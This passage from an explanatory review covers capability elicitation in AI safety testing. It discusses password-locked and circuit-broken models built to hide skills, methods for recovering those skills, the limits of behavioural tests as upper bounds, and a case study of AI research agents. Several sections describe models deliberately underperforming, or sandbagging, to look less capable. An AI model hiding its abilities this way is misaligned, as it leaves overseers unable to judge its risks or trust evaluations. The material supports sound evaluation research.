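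Even then, the method assumes that the next model differs from earlier ones only in degree. Reasoning models broke that assumption for Pimpale and colleagues within a year. An evaluator can partly check the assumption by leaving out the strongest model already tested and predicting its score from the weaker ones. If the prediction misses by 20 points, an estimate for an untested model should carry an uncertainty of at least 20 points.

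## Whether elicitation can show that a skill is absent

A forecast gives a best guess at an agent's score, but safety decisions often need an upper limit on that score. A company that releases a model because its testers could not get it to attack a computer network is assuming that its users won't be able to either.

Suppose a skill becomes dangerous once an agent succeeds in a share τ of attempts. In the earlier notation, model M has the skill if

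p(M, h, b) ≥ τ for at least one scaffold h in H and one budget b in B,

and lacks it if

p(M, h, b) < τ for every h in H and every b in B.

A model that fails in a few scaffolds may still have the skill, because an untried scaffold might work. A single success is enough to prove that it does, provided that the tasks and the scorer are sound. Barnett and Thiergart give an example from a security benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. GPT-4 Turbo originally exploited only 5% of the benchmark's buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. In a new scaffold from a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several.

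Barnett and Thiergart conclude that behavioural tests cannot set upper bounds on what a model can do, because evaluators have no principled way to know whether elicitation has reached the model's best performance. This undermines many safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe), which often assume that a model can't do harm with a skill it never showed in tests. Gringras and Salahshoor, who credit Apollo Research, METR and AISI with diagnosing the problem, argue that a capability claim that leaves out how the model was elicited describes only one test configuration. Tests are also in short supply, a problem often called the evals gap, and those that exist for a dangerous skill usually cover only a few of the ways a model could cause harm.

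A failure is still some evidence. Let π be the probability, before the test, that the model has the skill, and s the probability that the test would reveal the skill if it were there. After a failure, the probability that the model has the skill is

π(1 − s) / (π(1 − s) + 1 − π).

If a model has a 50% chance of having a skill before testing, a failed test lowers that chance to 9% when elicitation reveals 90% of the skills that models have, but only to 33% when it reveals half of them. For ordinary models, nobody can measure the share that elicitation reveals, because nobody knows which skills the tests missed.

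### Models that hide a known skill

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) tested elicitation on skills they had hidden themselves and so knew were present. They trained models to answer well when the prompt contains a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it does not. They then tried to restore the skills without the password and compared the resulting scores with the models' scores when given the password.

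They say a model *exhibits* a capability if it gives good answers on typical inputs, and *possesses* it if some reasonable prompt gets it to give such answers. A prompt is unreasonable if it supplies the capability itself. For example, asking a model to act as a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt is not. This is similar to the earlier rule against scaffolds that contain the answers.

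Their main method was fine-tuning, or training the model further on examples of correct answers. On coding and maths problems, a handful of good demonstrations brought the locked model close to its score with the password, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, took a few hundred, probably because an answer letter teaches the model less than a full written solution. Training on one locked subject usually restored performance on others, even when each had its own password. Training on a subject that they had never locked did not help much.

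Fine-tuning worked less well in three situations:

- On code critiques, where the model explains what is wrong with a program, the score never reached the level with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues had used reinforcement learning to make the hidden skill better than the reference critiques, so those critiques could not teach all of it.
- When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, Llama-7B, the locked model overtook its teacher but often stayed far below its own hidden level, regardless of how many demonstrations it saw.
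- When they had no demonstrations and could only reward correct answers, the method depended on how often the locked model was right by chance. It recovered most of the skill on coding and critiques but did worse on maths, where the locked model imitated a very poor mathematician.

The last failure follows from how such training works. In one version, the model writes 640 answers per round and learns from the best 64. If one answer in 50 is correct, a round contains about 13 correct ones. If only one in 1,000 is correct, more than half of the rounds give the model no correct answer to learn from.

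The failure with weak demonstrations matters most for dangerous skills. Human experts can write good demonstrations of tasks they can do themselves, but not of tasks the model does better than they do. Greenblatt and colleagues say their result weakens the conclusions from Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude.

### Other elicitation methods and harder locks

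*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared fine-tuning with prompting and activation steering, which changes the model's internal activations while it runs. It also introduced a harder lock that adds circuit-breaking, training that diverts the model's internal processing when the password is missing. Prompting recovered the hidden skill on multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, but steering did not. On programming tasks with the harder lock, prompting failed too. *The Elicitation Game* recommends fine-tuning overall.

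In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) dispute the result on steering. Earlier steering added a fixed vector to the activations, but they instead set one component of the activations to the value it has when the model answers honestly. In a model they examined closely, accuracy stayed low until that component had moved about 60% of the way to the honest value, and then jumped. Adding a vector that moves the component less than this would therefore seem to have no effect.

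On eleven password-locked models, this method recovered 94% to 101% of the gap between locked and unlocked accuracy, and fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103%. But the reference value for honest performance came from runs with the password, and an outside tester would not have the password. When Le and colleagues built a reference without any password, they recovered only about 28% of the gap on hazardous-knowledge questions.

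No method the researchers tried, including fine-tuning, recovered more than 19% of the gap on their own version of the circuit-breaking lock. The model still answered almost as well as the original when given the password, so a tester without the password would have wrongly concluded that the skill was missing.

The scoring method could also have misled a tester. On the circuit-broken model released with *The Elicitation Game*, the new steering method seemed to recover 89% of the gap when Le and colleagues scored only which answer letter the model preferred. Recovery fell to 35% when the model wrote freely, and much of that text was incoherent.

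Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) found in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* that fine-tuning was unreliable even on the simpler lock. They tested two Mistral models from *The Elicitation Game*, a base model and one trained to follow instructions, each with both kinds of lock. Their own method retrains only a few attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information between words. The table shows accuracy in percent.

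| Method | Password lock, base | Password lock, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Writing the start of the answer | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Retraining selected heads | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

On the password locks, five examples in the prompt did far better than fine-tuning the whole model, but fine-tuning did better on the circuit-broken base model. Fine-tuning was also unstable, with a standard deviation of 17 points between trials on the first model. Too little training data is a likely cause, because Niyigaba and colleagues trained on only a small number of demonstrations, while Greenblatt and colleagues had needed a few hundred for multiple-choice questions.

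The chance s of finding a hidden skill therefore depends on the method, the lock and the amount of training data. In these studies it ranges from almost zero to near certainty. A tester who doesn't know why a model fails should try several methods, keep the best result and check it on new questions.

### Why a natural failure may be different

Greenblatt and colleagues list several reasons why real hidden skills may be harder to find than skills locked behind a password. A natural failure may depend on the context in more complicated ways than whether a password is present. The weak behaviour in their experiments came from a model trained to imitate good answers, which gave reinforcement learning a useful starting point. Locking also trained the model to do the task well whenever it saw the password, which may have made the hidden skill unusually prominent and easy to bring back.

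An experiment tested part of this worry on small models that learned the lock from the start of training. Unlocking them took two to four times as much data as unlocking models that learned it later. They did unlock in the end, which is reassuring, but the toy task only involved applying simple functions to four digits.

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* is more optimistic about how much we can learn from artificial locks. If a model does badly because of one simple rule, training that rewards good answers should remove the rule however it arose. Success on several different kinds of lock would then be fairly strong evidence that the method also works on natural failures. The circuit-breaking results count against this, since fine-tuning worked almost perfectly on one kind of lock and hardly at all on another. But the inventors of the harder lock designed it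 to resist elicitation, and ordinary training isn't designed to do that.

Redwood Research also points out that a lock can test elicitation only up to a level developers already know how to reach. It can't show whether an elicitation method would find a skill that nobody has seen the model use.

Greenblatt and colleagues note that fine-tuning does not help estimate what a model would gain from tools or a better scaffold. In CORE-Agent, for example, GPT-5.4 found an empty data folder. Its run in Codex showed that it already had the skill to solve the task, and fine-tuning on good answers would not have repaired the folder. Password-lock experiments therefore provide little evidence about the scaffold and budget gaps that make up most elicitation failures in agent tests.

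A model could also underperform on purpose and behave exactly like one without the skill. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) therefore holds that behavioural tests give no upper bound on what a model can do unless the model cooperates.

### Limiting the claim to particular users

Nobody can test every possible scaffold, but a safety decision may only need to cover the people who will have access to the model. Let Hᵤ be the scaffolds that a group of users u could build or obtain, and Bᵤ the budgets available to them. The relevant capability is then the one defined earlier, with the maximum taken only over Hᵤ and Bᵤ.

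Redwood Research argues that testers can estimate an upper bound on what users could get a model to do if the testers are at least as capable as those users. Its example is a team of 100 full-time contractors, who probably outnumber all the lone terrorists who might misuse the model and are each likely to be more skilled. The team can also read any elicitation research that those attackers can read. But it could not stand in for the whole machine-learning research community, so the same tests would not support an upper bound for a model that anyone can download and modify.

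A finding that a skill is absent also holds only while the conditions of use stay fixed. Scaffolds and training methods keep improving, so Redwood Research proposes testing under a cautious version of current conditions and repeating the tests as the methods advance. This works only while the model stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can still restrict it if a new result is worrying.

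Barnett and Thiergart accept this approach in principle for human misuse, but think current tests fall well short of it. Testers can have advantages over attackers, such as a version of the model without safety training and permission to fine-tune it, but those advantages disappear if someone steals the model. Testers may also be much less capable than a hostile government, whose abilities are largely secret. And the approach doesn't cover an AI system acting on its own, which might use abilities that no human tester found.

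AISI adjusts its elicitation to different attackers according to their technical skill, their knowledge of the subject and the computing power they can afford. Its checklist for experiments includes a suitable baseline, a pilot study, a search for serious faults in the scaffold, and reports of negative as well as positive results. Token budgets need particular care because agents solved some of AISI's cyber tasks only when given more than 10 million tokens, at about $10 a run. A ceiling measured at 10 million tokens would therefore be too low for an attacker with $10 to spend per attempt.

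Developers also need to leave a margin for methods that nobody has invented yet. The jump from 5% to 71% in the Naptime example multiplied the odds of success by about 47. If a later scaffold could do the same for another skill, a developer who wants to be confident that the success rate will stay below 5% would need a rate below about 0.11% in its own tests. Showing that would take roughly 2,650 independent tasks with no successes, and few agent benchmarks are that large. A smaller margin with regular retesting is more realistic, but it only works for models that the developer can still withdraw.

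### How researchers defended a negative result

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, report a failure and examine in detail whether poor elicitation caused it. They took the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers and gave each to an agent with six days and $3,000 for model calls. The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 with extra-high reasoning in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold. Researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the two results and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

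The agents did all the engineering, including repairing rented computers and running hundreds of experiments. A similar setup with an older model had also built and released an iPhone app. These successes make it unlikely that the scaffold was simply broken. The agents failed mainly at judging evidence and changing direction. For example, they dropped their best ideas after small, weak experiments.

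Both agents left more than half of their budget unspent, so money was not the obvious limit. A scaffold that kept them working might still have got more out of them. Kirgis and colleagues tested this on one of the papers with a second model and scaffold, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. A program restarted the agent whenever it stopped early and gave it a review of its draft each time. The agent spent the full $3,000 in just over two days and made most of the same mistakes.

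That rerun is the best part of the defence, although Kirgis and colleagues put less work into its scaffold than into the first one. For the main setup, they had made revisions after pilot runs, switched on reasoning and asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the scaffold. Claude improved it little, but reasoning helped, since the pilot runs without it produced papers too poor to send to the reviewers.

Kirgis and colleagues deal less convincingly with another possible cause of the failure, a software conflict in OpenClaw that kept crashing the agents' sessions. With each reset, an agent lost some of what it had in its context. This happened 14 times in one run and five times in the other. They argue that the conflict made no meaningful difference because the two papers were about equally bad. But both runs had resets, and the paper from the run with 14 got the lower score. The Codex rerun is better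 evidence that the conflict did not cause the failure.

The researchers could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in AI research. Two-thirds of the collaborators they surveyed thought that limits of the scaffold might explain a failure. The sample was also only two attempts. Judged by acceptance alone, both failed, which is compatible with a success rate as high as 78%. The reviews and logs are more informative than that count, because they show that the papers were far below the standard and that the same errors occurred in different setups.

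Kirgis and colleagues call their results early evidence that today's frontier models cannot answer open-ended research questions that take weeks. The results are good evidence that these agents, with the time and money they were given, would not have produced an acceptable paper on these two questions. Extending that conclusion to all frontier models requires testing stronger models and better scaffolds, which Kirgis and colleagues plan to do next.

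### What rules and company policies require

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary set of commitments that helps companies show they comply with the AI Act. For the most capable models, signatories agree to use elicitation that is at least state of the art and that matches both what realistic attackers could do and the tools and scaffolds the company expects ordinary users to have. When deciding whether a risk is acceptable, they must also include a safety margin for elicitation that fell short and for improvements after the test. The Code does not fix the size of this margin.

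Company policies have used similar standards. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, tests are meant to approximate the full capability that the attackers OpenAI has in mind could extract, by using the strongest settings and a version of the model that rarely refuses. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company has since rewritten, called for testing models without safety training and considering the scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could use.

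All three documents tie elicitation to a particular group of attackers, as Redwood Research recommends. This makes the task manageable, but the result depends on how well the company guesses who those attackers are and what resources they have. Outsiders can check that guess only if the company publishes it. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) proposes that providers report their results as lower bounds, along with the test conditions. It also recommends elicitation testing before a company publishes a model's weights, since the company can't take the model back if someone later finds a better scaffold.
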